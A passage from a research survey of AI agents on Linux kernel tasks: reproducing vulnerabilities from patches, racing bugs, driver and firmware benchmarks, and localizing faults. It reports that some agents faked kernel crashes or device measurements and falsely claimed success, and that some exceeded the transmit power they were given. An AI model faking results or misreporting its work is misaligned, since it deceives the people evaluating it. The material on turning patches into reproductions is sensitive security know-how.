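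This is good evidence that memory does not account for most of the successes, since an agent that relied on it would have done badly on the later cases. Memory may still have contributed, though. The groups are so small that the confidence interval for Codex Max's six-point difference extends to about 26 points in favour of the older bugs. KernelCTF also publishes write-ups only after a delay, so the write-up for a bug fixed in the summer of 2024 may have come too late for the training data. That would make the two groups more alike and could hide part of any effect.

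The 52.4% figure is the safer estimate of how the agent would do with a newly released fix. Three of the six cases that Codex Max solved on its first upload also had fixes dated after the cutoff, so not all of those quick successes came from recall.

### Agents against a fuzzer

Before K-Repro, the best automatic method for this task was a fuzzer. *SyzDirect* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapted Syzkaller to concentrate on one chosen place in the kernel instead of exploring all of it.

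Most of the difficulty is in choosing the right system calls. Linux has around 330, but many do different things depending on their arguments, and Syzkaller distinguishes nearly 4,200 variants. SyzDirect analyses the kernel's source to work out which variants can lead to the target, which other calls have to come first, and what values some of the arguments need. In one example, a standard analysis listed 235 system calls that might reach the faulty code, and SyzDirect narrowed them down to a single variant. SyzDirect then generates test programs that include the required calls and spends most of its effort on those that come closest to the target.

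Tan and colleagues tested SyzDirect on 100 bugs from Syzbot, with ten 24-hour runs for each bug. SyzDirect reproduced 42 of the bugs at least once, while plain Syzkaller reproduced 10 in the same time.

Pu and colleagues tested K-Repro, running Codex Max, on the 85 bugs from this collection whose kernels they could rebuild. It reproduced 57 of them (67%) at an average cost of $2.19 per case. A successful reproduction took an average of 17 minutes with K-Repro and 11.7 hours with SyzDirect, according to published figures.

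The different denominators cannot explain the agent's lead. Even if K-Repro had failed on all 15 missing bugs, it would have reproduced 57 of 100, against SyzDirect's 42. And even if all of SyzDirect's successes were among the other 85 bugs, its rate on those would be 49%, against K-Repro's 67%.

The comparison favours the fuzzer, SyzDirect, because it got credit for a bug if any of ten runs succeeded, while Pu and colleagues normally gave K-Repro one run per case. Tan and colleagues' bug-by-bug results add up to 250 successes in 1,000 runs, so running SyzDirect once on each bug would have reproduced about 25 on average.

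The comparison of times is unfair to the fuzzer, SyzDirect. Its 11.7-hour average covers all ten runs for each bug it reproduced and counts every failed run as the full 24 hours. Successful runs averaged about 3.4 hours. The agent was therefore about 12 times as fast when both succeeded, rather than the 41 times that the published averages imply. On four easy bugs, SyzDirect needed less than ten minutes.

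A difference in how crashes were checked could also have inflated K-Repro's score. Tan and colleagues checked by hand that each crash came from the intended bug, while K-Repro's automatic check accepts any kernel crash. Pu and colleagues describe a manual check, but it covers the KernelCTF cases, not the ones compared here. Still, K-Repro would keep its lead unless more than a quarter of its 57 successes came from the wrong bug.

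Memorisation is harder to rule out as an explanation. The bugs come from kernel versions up to 6.2, released in early 2023, and Tan and colleagues selected only bugs for which Syzbot already had a working reproducer. Codex Max's training data could therefore have included a reproducer for every bug, and there is no group of later bugs to compare them with. Pu and colleagues justify using the collection by citing their cutoff test on KernelCTF, but a short Syzbot reproducer may be easier for a model to memorise than a long write-up of an exploit.

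However, a fuzzer originally found every bug in the collection, and Tan and colleagues had removed those that did not reliably cause a crash, so it would be hard to find better conditions for SyzDirect. An agent that outperforms SyzDirect here, even with some help from memory, probably has a larger advantage on KernelCTF, where fuzzers could have discovered very few of the bugs.

Fuzzers may still be useful alongside agents. GREBE, another directed fuzzer that Tan and colleagues tested, reproduced only 19 of the 100 bugs in seven-day runs, but SyzDirect had missed nine of those. Pu and colleagues suggest combining an agent with a fuzzer for race conditions in particular, where K-Repro did much worse than on other bugs.

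### The vulnerabilities that K-Repro never reproduced

K-Repro could not reproduce some vulnerabilities with either model in any version of the experiment. Pu and colleagues examined the 13 of these that had a published KernelCTF write-up, which let them compare the agent's reasoning with the true explanation. The test environment caused three of the failures. In two others, the agent could not make the concurrent operations overlap within a very short window. In the remaining eight, it had misunderstood the bug.

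One of these eight involves the packet filter, which stores firewall rules in lists called chains. Rules can also refer to sets, which are collections of items such as network addresses. The developer's fix blocked one way of deactivating a set, and the commit message also mentioned sets. The agent concluded that the kernel was releasing a set while other code was still using it, and spent its attempts trying to trigger that. The attempts had no effect because the memory released too early belonged to a chain, and neither the commit message nor the changed lines mentioned chains.

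Anyone reading that patch might have started with the same guess, but the agent stuck to it even though each failed attempt was evidence against it. After each failure, the agent tried another way of triggering the same imagined bug. Pu and colleagues recommend that future agents consider several explanations from the start, use hints from automatic analysis of the source code, and drop an explanation when the corruption it predicts does not appear.

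Shallow reading can cause the same kind of failure, as it did with another vulnerability that appears only when the kernel uses a particular one of its several types of encryption code. Most of the agents read the files that define the encryption system's interface and never discovered that the type mattered. Only one run read the code behind the interface, and it reproduced the bug. This run used Codex Max with the simpler prompt, even though that prompt lacked the advice to analyse carefully. A single success may well be luck.

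This case is not among the 64, so 64% is not quite the limit of what these models could do. Changing the instructions sometimes helps when repeating the same attempt doesn't. The breakdown of the 13 may not apply to other failures, because vulnerabilities without a public write-up could be difficult for different reasons.

### Better descriptions and newer systems

VEGA, a later agent system, reportedly reproduced 95% of the KernelCTF vulnerabilities it was given. This isn't directly comparable with K-Repro's 56%, because VEGA starts from a full bug report and K-Repro from a patch. A good report explains the fault, and K-Repro misidentified the fault in eight of the 13 failures. K-Repro's success rate also rose with the quality of the description, from 39% with no commit message to 75% in the eight cases where the message gave concrete steps.

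Some of the improvement probably comes from a better system, since even 75% is well short of 95%. Running VEGA on patches alone would show how much. VEGA's rate is relevant to a maintainer who wants to confirm a detailed report. K-Repro's is closer to what an attacker could achieve by watching for new fixes and working backwards from them, though its models date from late 2025 and an attacker today would have better ones.

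The success rate can be far lower when agents get less help. *ReproBench* (2026) covers software vulnerabilities in general and gives the agent only a CVE identifier, the catalogue number of a publicly known flaw. The agent has to identify the flaw, obtain the right version of the software and get it running before trying to reproduce the flaw. K-Repro's agent did not have to do most of this work, because a script had already built and booted the right kernel. On *ReproBench*, agents succeeded for 5.3% of the combinations of vulnerability and model. In 45.3% of runs, they simulated the vulnerability instead of reproducing it.

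Newer agents have also attempted tasks that go beyond reproduction. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* tested three coding agents on 40 known vulnerabilities in the Linux and Windows kernels. The agents triggered bugs and crashed the kernel, but failed to gain the finer control over it that the tasks required. A 95% reproduction rate therefore does not imply a similar rate of working exploits.

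The largest count so far comes from a system that searches for new flaws. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in isolated environments. That total has no success rate because the system chose its own targets, but it is 17 times the number of vulnerabilities in the whole KernelCTF collection that Pu and colleagues used.

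## How much do concurrency and hardware limit agents?

Agents are clearly weak at handling race conditions in kernel work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the stronger of the two models that ran K-Repro, reproduced only 7 of 24 races, compared with 49 of 76 other bugs. The effect of hardware is harder to measure because kernel tests nearly always run in virtual machines, which excludes bugs that need a physical device.

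### Why timing matters

The race in the imaginary network driver occurs if two processor cores do the following in this order:

| Step | Core 1, running the timer's code | Core 2, closing the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the address of the session | |
| 2 | | Cancels the timer, too late to stop code that is already running |
| 3 | | Releases the session's memory |
| 4 | Writes to the released memory | |

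To trigger this bug, a program has to make the right system calls and make the last one, which closes the connection, at the right moment. If core 2 cancels the timer before step 1, the timer's code never runs. If core 1 writes before step 3, the memory still belongs to the session, so the write does no harm.

Suppose the window lasts two microseconds and the program can time its closing call only to within a millisecond. Each attempt then has about a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the window, and 1,000 attempts have an 86% chance of hitting it at least once. Repetition doesn't help a program that makes the wrong calls. When an attempt fails, the agent sees no crash in either case, so it may drop a correct explanation after a run of bad luck or spend hours repeating a wrong one.

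A debugger can make this worse. When core 1 reaches a breakpoint, the debugger stops the other cores too, but core 2 may keep running for a few microseconds, which can be longer than the whole window. The cores then resume with their relative timing changed, so the agent may miss a crash that would have happened, or see one that almost never happens without the breakpoint. Pu and colleagues found that information from the debugger rarely helped to reproduce races, though they did not test whether disturbed timing was the reason. They thought success depended on understanding which operations had to overlap and then making them overlap.

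*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a real race in Linux's bonding driver, which combines several network cards into one. To broadcast a packet, the driver gives a copy to every card but the last, which gets the original. It loops through a snapshot of the card list but checks separately whether each card is the last. If another thread changes the list in the meantime, the kernel can release the same packet twice.

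Fuzzers have trouble with race conditions because they usually keep the inputs that reach new code. An attempt that misses the timing window by a microsecond runs the same code as one that misses it by a second, so the fuzzer has no signal that it is getting closer. Fuzzing with help from a language model eventually produced the crash. An agent then worked out from the crash report that a race was the likely cause, and wrote a proof of concept to check.

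### K-Repro's results on races

| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race conditions | 7 | 17 | 29% | 7/17 = 0.41 |
| Other bugs | 49 | 27 | 64% | 49/27 = 1.81 |

The odds of reproducing a bug are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. They were 7/17 for races and 49/27 for other bugs, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.23. With only 24 races the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.62), but even the top of that range is a considerable disadvantage. The weaker model, GPT-5.1 Codex, reproduced 5 of the 24 races and 42 of the 76 other bugs, for a similar ratio of 0.21.

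This gap remains when the comparison includes only use-after-free bugs and double-free bugs (where the kernel releases the same memory twice). Codex Max reproduced 6 of the 22 that were races and 36 of the 60 that were not, for an odds ratio of 0.25. These bugs made up 22 of the 23 races with a common type of memory error, so some of the overall gap could still come from the type of error if these bugs are hard to reproduce whether or not they are races.

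### Use-after-free errors and out-of-bounds errors

Use-after-free and double-free bugs seem to be harder in their own right. Codex Max reproduced 42 of 82, compared with 14 of 16 out-of-bounds bugs. The unadjusted odds ratio is (42/40)/(14/2), or 0.15. Races are more common among the use-after-free and double-free bugs, so Pu and colleagues used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares the two types separately among races and among other bugs, then combines the results.

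| Codex Max | Use-after-free or double-free: reproduced / failed | Out-of-bounds: reproduced / failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race conditions | 6 / 16 | 1 / 0 | 23 |
| Other bugs | 36 / 24 | 13 / 2 | 75 |

For each row, the method multiplies the successes of the first type by the failures of the second and divides by the row's total. This gives 6 × 0 / 23 = 0 for races and 36 × 2 / 75 = 0.96 for the rest. It then multiplies the failures of the first type by the successes of the second, which gives 16 × 1 / 23 = 0.70 and 24 × 13 / 75 = 4.16. The adjusted odds ratio is the first sum divided by the second:

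(0 + 0.96) / (0.70 + 4.16) = 0.20

Adjusting for races therefore raises the ratio only from 0.15 to 0.20. The result is statistically significant (*p* = 0.023), as is the ratio of 0.13 for the weaker model (*p* = 0.002).

Out-of-bounds accesses are probably easier to trigger than use-after-free errors because they often take only one bad number, such as a length that the kernel fails to check. To trigger a use-after-free error, the agent has to get the kernel to allocate an object, release it and then use it again, perhaps in three different parts of the code.

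However, the estimate rests on only 16 out-of-bounds bugs. Only one of them is a race, and Codex Max failed on just two. If it had failed on two more that were not races, the adjusted ratio would have been 0.46 and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that races are hard is firmer because it doesn't depend on so few failures.

### A bug that needed the right encryption code

Even the right calls at the right moment may not trigger a bug if the kernel handles them with different code than the bug requires. This was the difficulty with the encryption bug that only one run of K-Repro reproduced. Linux chooses an implementation of each encryption method at runtime. Some implementations process requests immediately, while one called cryptd queues them for later. The bug requires enough simultaneous requests to create a backlog, which happens reliably only with a queue.

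The successful agent searched the kernel's encryption code for the cause of the backlog, found that the backlog depended on which implementation the kernel used, and forced the kernel to use a queued one. The other runs would have failed even with a correct build configuration, because the kernel already contained the necessary code but wasn't using it.

The same PoC can therefore work on one machine and fail on another. For example, if the second machine's processor has instructions for encryption, Linux may use an implementation that relies on them and never builds up a queue.

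### Letting the agent control the timing

Agents handle races better when they can decide which thread runs next instead of leaving it to chance. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a system that lets them do this for ordinary C and C++ programs. The system pauses each thread just before it uses a shared variable and lets only one thread run at a time. Earlier tools like this chose the next thread largely at random or from statistics about previous runs. In REINS, an agent reads the code and writes a short plan that specifies the order of a few events and the value a variable must have at a certain point. The scheduler follows the plan and makes all its other choices at random.

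One bug that REINS found was in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. The engine keeps a list of code blocks and a flag that records whether the list is empty. When the main thread removes the last block, it determines that the list is empty but updates the flag slightly later. If a worker thread adds a block in between, the main thread sets the flag to "empty" even though the list now contains a block, and the engine skips a safety check.

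The agent's first plan made the main thread set the flag after the worker had added its block. The threads ran as planned, but the engine didn't crash because the worker soon added another block, which corrected the flag before anything read it. The agent worked this out from the result and wrote a second plan, with four events in order and a condition on the flag, which crashed the engine. An agent that couldn't control the threads would have seen only that the engine didn't crash, and could not have told whether its idea or its timing was wrong.

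The largest test used 1,500 artificial bugs in 75 versions of 15 programs, with five hours for each version. REINS, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 769 of the bugs. The best tool without an agent found 731, and choosing threads at random found 439. REINS's lead of 38 bugs is small, given that each tool ran only once. On another 52 programs with one bug each, REINS found 48 and the next two best tools found 47 and 46. REINS never needed more than about 100 runs of a program, whereas the others needed thousands for the hardest bugs. But it was much slower because the agent's reasoning took so long.

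A smaller experiment on five versions of the video encoder x264 gives a better idea of what the agent contributes:

| Setup | Bugs found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full REINS | 68 |
| Without reading the source code first | 56 |
| General agent with the same scheduler | 46 |
| Without a record of what the threads did | 41 |
| Random choice of threads | 30 |

The agent did best when it had both the source code and a record of which threads had used which variables. The record alone is not enough because most unprotected uses of a shared variable are harmless, as *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) also points out for Java programs. REINS had some of its best results on x264, but on the ray tracer in the main test it found only 36 bugs, while the best tool without an agent found 60. Many of the bugs it missed required a variable to build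 up to a particular value over a long series of thread switches, which a plan with a few events can't bring about.

REINS has not been tried on a kernel, where a scheduler would also have to handle device interrupts. The experiments therefore do not show how much this approach would improve on 7 races out of 24.

Engineers can also avoid timing problems by checking a formal model, a precise description of what a system may do. For models written in the language TLA+, a program called a model checker goes through every state the model can reach, including those a real run would very rarely reach. Several benchmarks now test language models on this work. In *SysMoBench* (2025), they write TLA+ models of existing systems, and in *TLA+-Bench* (2026), they write specifications from English descriptions. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), agents write proofs that a computer can check, for instance that a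 group of servers never has two leaders at once.

A specification that makes no claims will pass the model checker, so *TLA+-Bench* has to separate meaningful passes from empty ones. Memorisation could also inflate scores because so few specifications are public. *ALIAS* (2026) tests for this with 111 tasks in which names have been changed so that a model can't succeed just by recalling the original text. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent can find races in Linux, because a proof about a formal model applies to the kernel only if the kernel's code behaves as the formal model does.

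### Which drivers can run without their devices?

In Linux releases 5.11 to 6.10, drivers accounted for 42% to 75% of the modified lines, according to *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (Kharlamova, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A driver controls its device by reading and writing small storage locations on it called registers, and the device signals the processor when it needs attention. An emulator that replaces the device has to imitate both the registers and the signals in software.

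QEMU imitates common network cards, disk controllers and USB controllers, and it also provides artificial devices that exist only for virtual machines. Drivers for any of these can run almost as they would on a physical computer. Linux itself can simulate some other hardware, such as a Wi-Fi radio. A test program can also imitate a USB device being plugged in. The fuzzer Syzkaller does this, so it can find bugs in drivers for television receivers and drawing tablets on a server that has neither.

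Many other devices have no such substitute. For example, QEMU cannot emulate a current AMD graphics chip, so running AMD's huge graphics drivers in QEMU doesn't test them properly. Such a driver still compiles and often loads, but Linux normally calls its device setup code only after detecting a device, so most of the driver never runs.

Kernel benchmarks have the same limit. The collections by Mathai and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues come from Syzbot, which tests kernels mainly in virtual machines. KernelCTF is even narrower. Pu and colleagues count 84 cases in networking, seven in BPF (a system for running small user-supplied programs inside the kernel), and only nine in everything else. Success rates were similar across these groups, from 53% to 67% for Codex Max, but they don't measure how well agents handle device drivers.

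The older Syzbot bugs on which K-Repro competed with a fuzzer are more varied. Codex Max reproduced all four bugs in wireless networking, all three in the code for disks and similar devices, and two of three in the code for simple displays. These samples are tiny, and every bug had to be reproducible in a virtual machine. The results suggest that agents can cope with kernel code close to the hardware, but they don't show how agents would do with a chip that behaves unexpectedly.

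### Keeping drivers up to date

Drivers are hard to run, so some benchmarks judge them mainly by whether they compile. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how changes to a function or data structure affect the drivers that depend on it. In Linux 7.2, a change to the most widely used library can affect about 5,300 driver files. The paper's benchmark, CoEvoBench, contains 316 tasks in which a model must update an old driver to work with a newer kernel.

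DeepSeek Flash, asked to write a patch directly, matched the developer's change in 41.0% of the 134 tasks where the old driver no longer compiles. It matched only 3.3% of the other 182, where the old code still compiles but developers have started to replace it with something better. That rate rose to 10.4% when Yang and colleagues marked the outdated code, so some of the difficulty is in noticing that anything needs to change. Some of the remaining mismatches may be due to the strict standard, because a review of patches that compiled but differed from the developer's found some acceptable alternatives as well as defective ones.

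A patch that compiles can easily be wrong. In 2016, a developer used an automatic rewriting rule to switch seven LED drivers to a newer function. In four of them, the change left the LED registered with the kernel after the driver's memory had been released. The code compiled cleanly, and the use-after-free bug stayed in Linux for more than four years. No language model was involved, but an agent graded only on whether its code compiles could make the same mistake and receive full credit. Testing would have exposed the bug only if someone had detached the driver while the system was running.

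Kharlamova and colleagues also tested whether compiled drivers initialized when a QEMU virtual machine started. Their system, AutoDriver, produced code that compiled for 56.4% of 55 driver updates, and most of those drivers initialized. This is better evidence than compilation alone, but a driver can initialize without ever exchanging data with a device. The test would also miss a mistake like the one in the LED drivers, which appears only at the end of the driver's life.

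### Firmware on simulated boards

No published test appears to have had agents repair Linux drivers with the physical devices attached. The closest evidence comes from firmware for microcontrollers, the small computers inside appliances, sensors and toys. This firmware is far smaller than Linux and often runs without an operating system, but it must handle the same kinds of registers, signals and timing.

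*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 598 firmware tasks, using simulations of four microcontrollers and 41 other parts, such as sensors, displays and motors. Hidden tests changed the inputs and checked whether the simulated hardware responded correctly. In one version, agents could only compile their programs. In another they could also run them and read the text output, and in a third they could change the inputs and inspect the simulated hardware as well.

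| What the agent could do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compile | 79.9% |
| Compile, run and read text output | 80.8% |
| Compile, run, change inputs and inspect hardware | 89.1% |

Agents given only a compiler produced code that compiled in 99.7% of cases, but about a fifth of those programs failed the hidden tests. Letting agents run the program hardly helped. In one task, the agent set the wrong control bit on a sensor that measures either ultraviolet or visible light, so the sensor never switched to ultraviolet and the program kept reporting zero. Zero is a normal reading indoors, and the agent took it as a sign that the program worked. It found the mistake when it could simulate ultraviolet light and the reading stayed at zero.

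Better access mattered less for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed at least 90% of the tasks on every board with only a compiler and 98.2% overall with full access. The weaker models gained more, especially when they wrote for Zephyr, a small operating system whose drivers need more explicit setup. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 failures by agents that had better access and found that in 43% of them the agent had overlooked a bug visible in its own test output. In another 35%, the agent had tried only normal inputs.

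To check whether the simulation was realistic, the researchers ran 60 of the programs on physical boards, and 59 gave the same result as in simulation. The exception read a compass chip incorrectly. It failed in the simulation, which followed the manufacturer's datasheet, but worked on the physical board because that board had a cheap copy of the chip that did not enforce one of the datasheet's rules. Simulation therefore seems reliable for common, well-documented parts. It is less clear whether it would be reliable for a complicated graphics or network chip whose documentation is incomplete or secret.

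Simulations can also remove the hardware problem almost entirely. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote controllers for pumps, heaters and valves on a simulated microcontroller. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs in the main experiment. But the controller received sensor readings and replied as lines of text, so the agent did not have to operate a sensor or valve through its electrical connections. The result is evidence about how well agents write control logic, including what to do when a sensor stops reporting, but not about how well they write drivers.

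### Tests with physical devices

Physical tests are rare partly because they cost much more, which is why *EmbedAgent* (2025) uses simulated boards. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) used real equipment in four tasks with radio transmitters and receivers. The easiest task was to transmit a steady signal. In the hardest, the agent had to program a small tag that sends data by reflecting another transmitter's signal, and make a commercial receiver accept the packets. If the tag's timer is off by half a percent, the program compiles and runs normally, but the receiver rejects every packet.

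Six models attempted each task once with ordinary coding tools and once with LoopHIL, which supplies tested commands for the equipment, expert notes and automatic checks. They completed 13 of 24 runs with ordinary tools and 19 of 24 with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, one model succeeded with ordinary tools and five with LoopHIL. The agents had the hardware in both cases and LoopHIL changed how easily they could use it, although Shah and colleagues describe the improvement as the effect of bringing hardware into the loop.

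The difference between models was just as large. The four larger models completed 12 of 16 runs with ordinary tools and all 16 with LoopHIL. The two small ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, completed one of eight with ordinary tools and three of eight with LoopHIL. They also made every false report of success, seven with ordinary tools and four with LoopHIL. In some of these runs, they invented the measurements in software, much as K-Repro's agents faked a few kernel crashes with the debugger. A benchmark that relied on an agent's own device readings would have counted these runs as successes.

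Mistakes with physical equipment can also affect the outside world. With ordinary tools, some agents transmitted at up to about 80 times the requested power (19 decibels above it). LoopHIL prevents this by checking each command before it reaches the transmitter.

Even with good tools, small changes in timing could make the agents fail. When agents also had to reduce the tag's power consumption in the hardest task, the number of models that completed it with LoopHIL fell from five to one. The extra work took time, and each attempt to save power could shift the tag's timing slightly. LoopHIL's checks tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did, so an agent could pass them all and still have a tag that the receiver couldn't pick up.

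## Can agents find the relevant code in a codebase of this size?

In 2024, a standard text search almost never found the faulty kernel file for a language model. Mathai and colleagues gave several models a crash report and a few source files in a single prompt and asked for a patch, allowing up to ten patches per bug. When the text search chose the files, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, stopped 2 of 279 crashes (0.72%). When the researchers supplied the files that the developer had changed, it stopped 15 (5.38%).

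In the unaided test, a search program called BM25 chose the files by ranking them on the words they shared with the crash report, giving rare words more weight. For only 2.9% of the bugs, its top three files included everything the developer had changed. Its top 20 did so for 10.5%. The top-three result is far better than random selection from the kernel's 50,000 files, but it left GPT-4 Turbo working on the wrong code nearly every time.

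Giving the model the right files wasn't enough either. For 51 bugs, the files exceeded the researchers' limit of 50,000 tokens per prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4 Turbo stopped the crash for only 6.6% of the other 228 bugs, and for 69 of those 228 it never produced a patch in a valid format.

### Why the model can't read everything

In mid-2025, the largest context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) held two million tokens. *Code Researcher* (Singh, Joel and colleagues, 2025) equates that with about 100,000 lines of code, so the kernel's 30 million lines would fill 300 windows. Samples of real kernel code have only about eight tokens per line, but even at that rate the kernel would fill 120 windows.

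Models often get worse at using information as the text around it grows, so a bigger context window would not solve the problem by itself. The security researcher Sean Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, measured this on ksmbd, the kernel's server for sharing files over a network. He had already found a use-after-free bug there by hand, in which the server could release its record of a logged-in user while other code could still reach it. He then asked OpenAI's o3 model to look for use-after-free bugs, 100 times with a small selection of the server's code and 100 times with a larger one. o3 had no tools, so it could use only the code he supplied.

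| Code supplied to o3 | Lines | Tokens | Runs that found the known bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request handler and related functions | 3,300 | 27,000 | 8 of 100 |
| All request handlers and related functions | 12,000 | 100,000 | 1 of 100 |

If the amount of code made no difference, a gap this wide would arise about 3.5% of the time, so the decline is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Heelan also used his knowledge of the bug to choose the smaller selection, following function calls to a depth of three because he knew this would include everything needed to understand it. Even so, o3 reported no bug in 66 of the runs on that selection, and 28 of its reports were false.

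But in the output from the larger selection, Heelan found a report of a bug that he hadn't known about and that the smaller selection could not have revealed. The bug is in the code that logs a user off, and it is a race between two connections that share a session. From the report, Heelan also realised that his own proposed fix for the first bug was inadequate. Choosing the code in advance makes the expected bug easier to find, but it misses every bug outside the selection.

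A program can select the code instead. In *slice*, noperator used a static analysis tool, which examines source code without running it, on all 26,400 lines of the file server's directory. The tool flagged 1,722 places where the code might use memory after it had been released, and a limit on the depth of function calls cut these to 217. GPT-5 mini then discarded all but about nine, which GPT-5 examined. This process found Heelan's first bug in all ten runs, at about $3.35 per run.

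The two models together read about 424,000 tokens per run, twice the size of the directory, but in pieces averaging under 2,000 tokens. The result isn't a controlled comparison with o3, since GPT-5 is a newer model and noperator wrote the search rule knowing which bug it had to match.

### How agents search

An agent decides what to read as it goes. After a crash, it usually starts from the stack trace, which is a better lead than the BM25 results suggest. Singh and colleagues could validate 200 of the 279 bugs from 2024, and for 74.5% of those 200, the crash report named every file the developer later changed. The BM25 searches also used crash reports, but BM25 treats a file path in a stack trace like any other text.

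From there the agent can look up a symbol, such as a function or data structure name, and read its definition. It can also search the text for every line that matches a pattern, for example to find every place that releases a certain kind of object. It can search the commit history for earlier changes whose message or code matches.

In the imaginary network driver, a KASAN report would point to the timer's code. The agent could look up the function that closes a connection and see that it releases the session without cancelling the timer. It might then find through a text search that other drivers cancel their timers first, and the commit history might contain a fix for the same mistake in other code.

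Agents differ in how many tools their scaffolds provide for finding code. *A^2Agent* (2026) lists the tools of several agents built for localization. Its own agent can look up names, follow links between pieces of code, and search file summaries and commits, whereas CodeScout explores the code using only a terminal.

### Reading widely before editing

Singh and colleagues at Microsoft built Code Researcher, an agent that can search symbols, text and commits. In each round it reviews what it has collected and can request several searches at once. Its instructions suggest following the calls and data that led to the crash, looking for code that departs from the usual pattern, and checking how the code has changed over time. For example, if a function uses a pointer without checking that it is valid, the agent can search for similar code to see whether a check is normal there. Once it has enough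 information, it discards irrelevant material, forms a hypothesis and writes a patch, which is then accepted or rejected based on a test on a running kernel.

The comparison below covers the 200 validated bugs, with five attempts at each. In the second column, OpenAI's o1 wrote the patches, though Code Researcher still used GPT-4o to search.

| How the model got its code | Crashes stopped, GPT-4o | Crashes stopped, o1 |
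|---|---|---|
| Files named in the crash report | 29.5% | 40.0% |
| Files the developer changed | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| SWE-agent's own search | 31.5% | not tested |
| Code Researcher's own search | 48.0% | 58.0% |

Code Researcher did better without being told which files were relevant than the same models did when given the right files. Extra computation may explain some of that lead, because the models given the files had only one call per attempt, while Code Researcher had up to 15. Computation alone doesn't explain its lead over SWE-agent, which also had 15 calls and gained only half a point when Singh and colleagues doubled that number.

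Code Researcher opened about ten files per attempt, while SWE-agent opened 1.33. For 90 bugs, both agents edited all the right files in at least one attempt. Code Researcher stopped 55 of those crashes (61.1%) and SWE-agent stopped 34 (37.8%). Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrounding code that Code Researcher had read, which is plausible because both agents used GPT-4o. But Code Researcher also edited the right files more often overall, so it probably did so in more than one attempt for many of the 90 bugs, giving it more chances to fix them.

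The evidence for searching the commit history is weaker. Singh and colleagues reran Code Researcher without commit search on the 96 bugs it had solved with GPT-4o, and it solved 76. They attribute the loss to the missing tool, but an agent rerun only on its successes will usually lose some anyway. K-Repro lost 11 of its 56 successes, about the same proportion, when Pu and colleagues just ran it again. Code Researcher's five attempts per bug should make its results steadier than K-Repro's, so the commit search may well have helped. A second run on the 96 bugs with all the tools would have shown how much.

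### Ranking the suspects

Other researchers test localization separately from repair. The system reads a bug report and ranks the files or functions most likely to be at fault. The researchers then check where the files or functions that the developer changed to fix the bug appear in the ranking.

*Taming System Complexity* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinuxFLBench, a benchmark of 250 bugs that users reported to the kernel's developers. Only 14.8% are crashes. Many of the others are failures of power management, networking or particular hardware, which crash-based benchmarks miss. With GPT-4o, SWE-agent ranked the right file first for 41.6% of the bugs, and two other systems did slightly worse. All three reach around 70% on the Python projects in SWE-bench. For 104 of the 250 kernel bugs, none of the three ranked the right file first.

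When all three failed, they had often found the right directory but chosen the wrong file in it, or had considered too few possible causes. K-Repro also considered too few causes when it kept testing a single wrong explanation. Zhou and colleagues wrote an add-on called LinuxFL+ to address both problems. It has the model reconsider every file in the directories it first chose, then propose further causes with the help of old emails between kernel developers. This raised SWE-agent's score from 41.6% to 52.4% and added about four cents to the cost per bug.

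Two newer systems look for the faults behind kernel crashes, using the program that triggers the bug as evidence. *Towards Better Linux Kernel Fault Localization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the first, CoHiKer, on 210 Syzbot bugs. CoHiKer makes small changes to the trigger program, runs each version, and has the model work out why some no longer crash the kernel.

In one case, the stack trace listed memory-management functions, but the fault was in the code for */proc*, a set of special files that programs read to learn about running processes. CoHiKer produced three variants of the input that triggered the crash, each with one argument changed, and two of them ran without a crash. The model inferred from the difference that the kernel was mishandling a particular request to scan a process's memory, and it ranked the right file first among 18 candidates.

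The second system, KernelDiag, also uses the kernel's log. *KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in the ext4 file system during a file lookup. The mistake came earlier, when the kernel accepted a damaged disk image that it should have rejected. The crash report never mentions the source file containing that mistake, but the log contains a checksum failure from the same stage. KernelDiag traces log messages to the source lines that printed them, so an agent can start from the warning and work backwards. Other agents start from the crash report and the trigger program, and KernelDiag combines their findings.

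| System and model | Bugs | Right file first | Right file in top ten | Right function first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 250 user reports | 41.6% | 58.4% | 8.9% |
| SWE-agent with LinuxFL+, GPT-4o | 250 user reports | 52.4% | 76.8% | 13.8% |
| CoHiKer, DeepSeek-V3 | 210 crashes | 55.2% | 89.1% | 32.9% |
| KernelDiag, DeepSeek-V3 | 279 crashes | 66.0% | 97.1% | 33.3% |

Crashes are easier to locate than most problems that users report, because a stack trace often contains the answer. KernelDiag's results on the 279 bugs from 2024 show how much this matters:

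| Right file ranked first | Crash evidence names the file (244 bugs) | Crash evidence does not (35 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelDiag | 70.9% | 31.4% |
| LinuxFL+ | 59.0% | 0% |
| Agentless | 57.4% | 0% |

Agentless takes a model through a fixed series of steps instead of letting it explore. Both Agentless and LinuxFL+ worked from the crash report alone, as their designers intended, so some of KernelDiag's advantage comes from having more evidence. KernelDiag put the right file in its top ten for 29 of the 35 difficult bugs, enough to give a developer a useful shortlist. It was less successful with functions, ranking the faulty one first for only six of the 115 bugs where the evidence did not name it.

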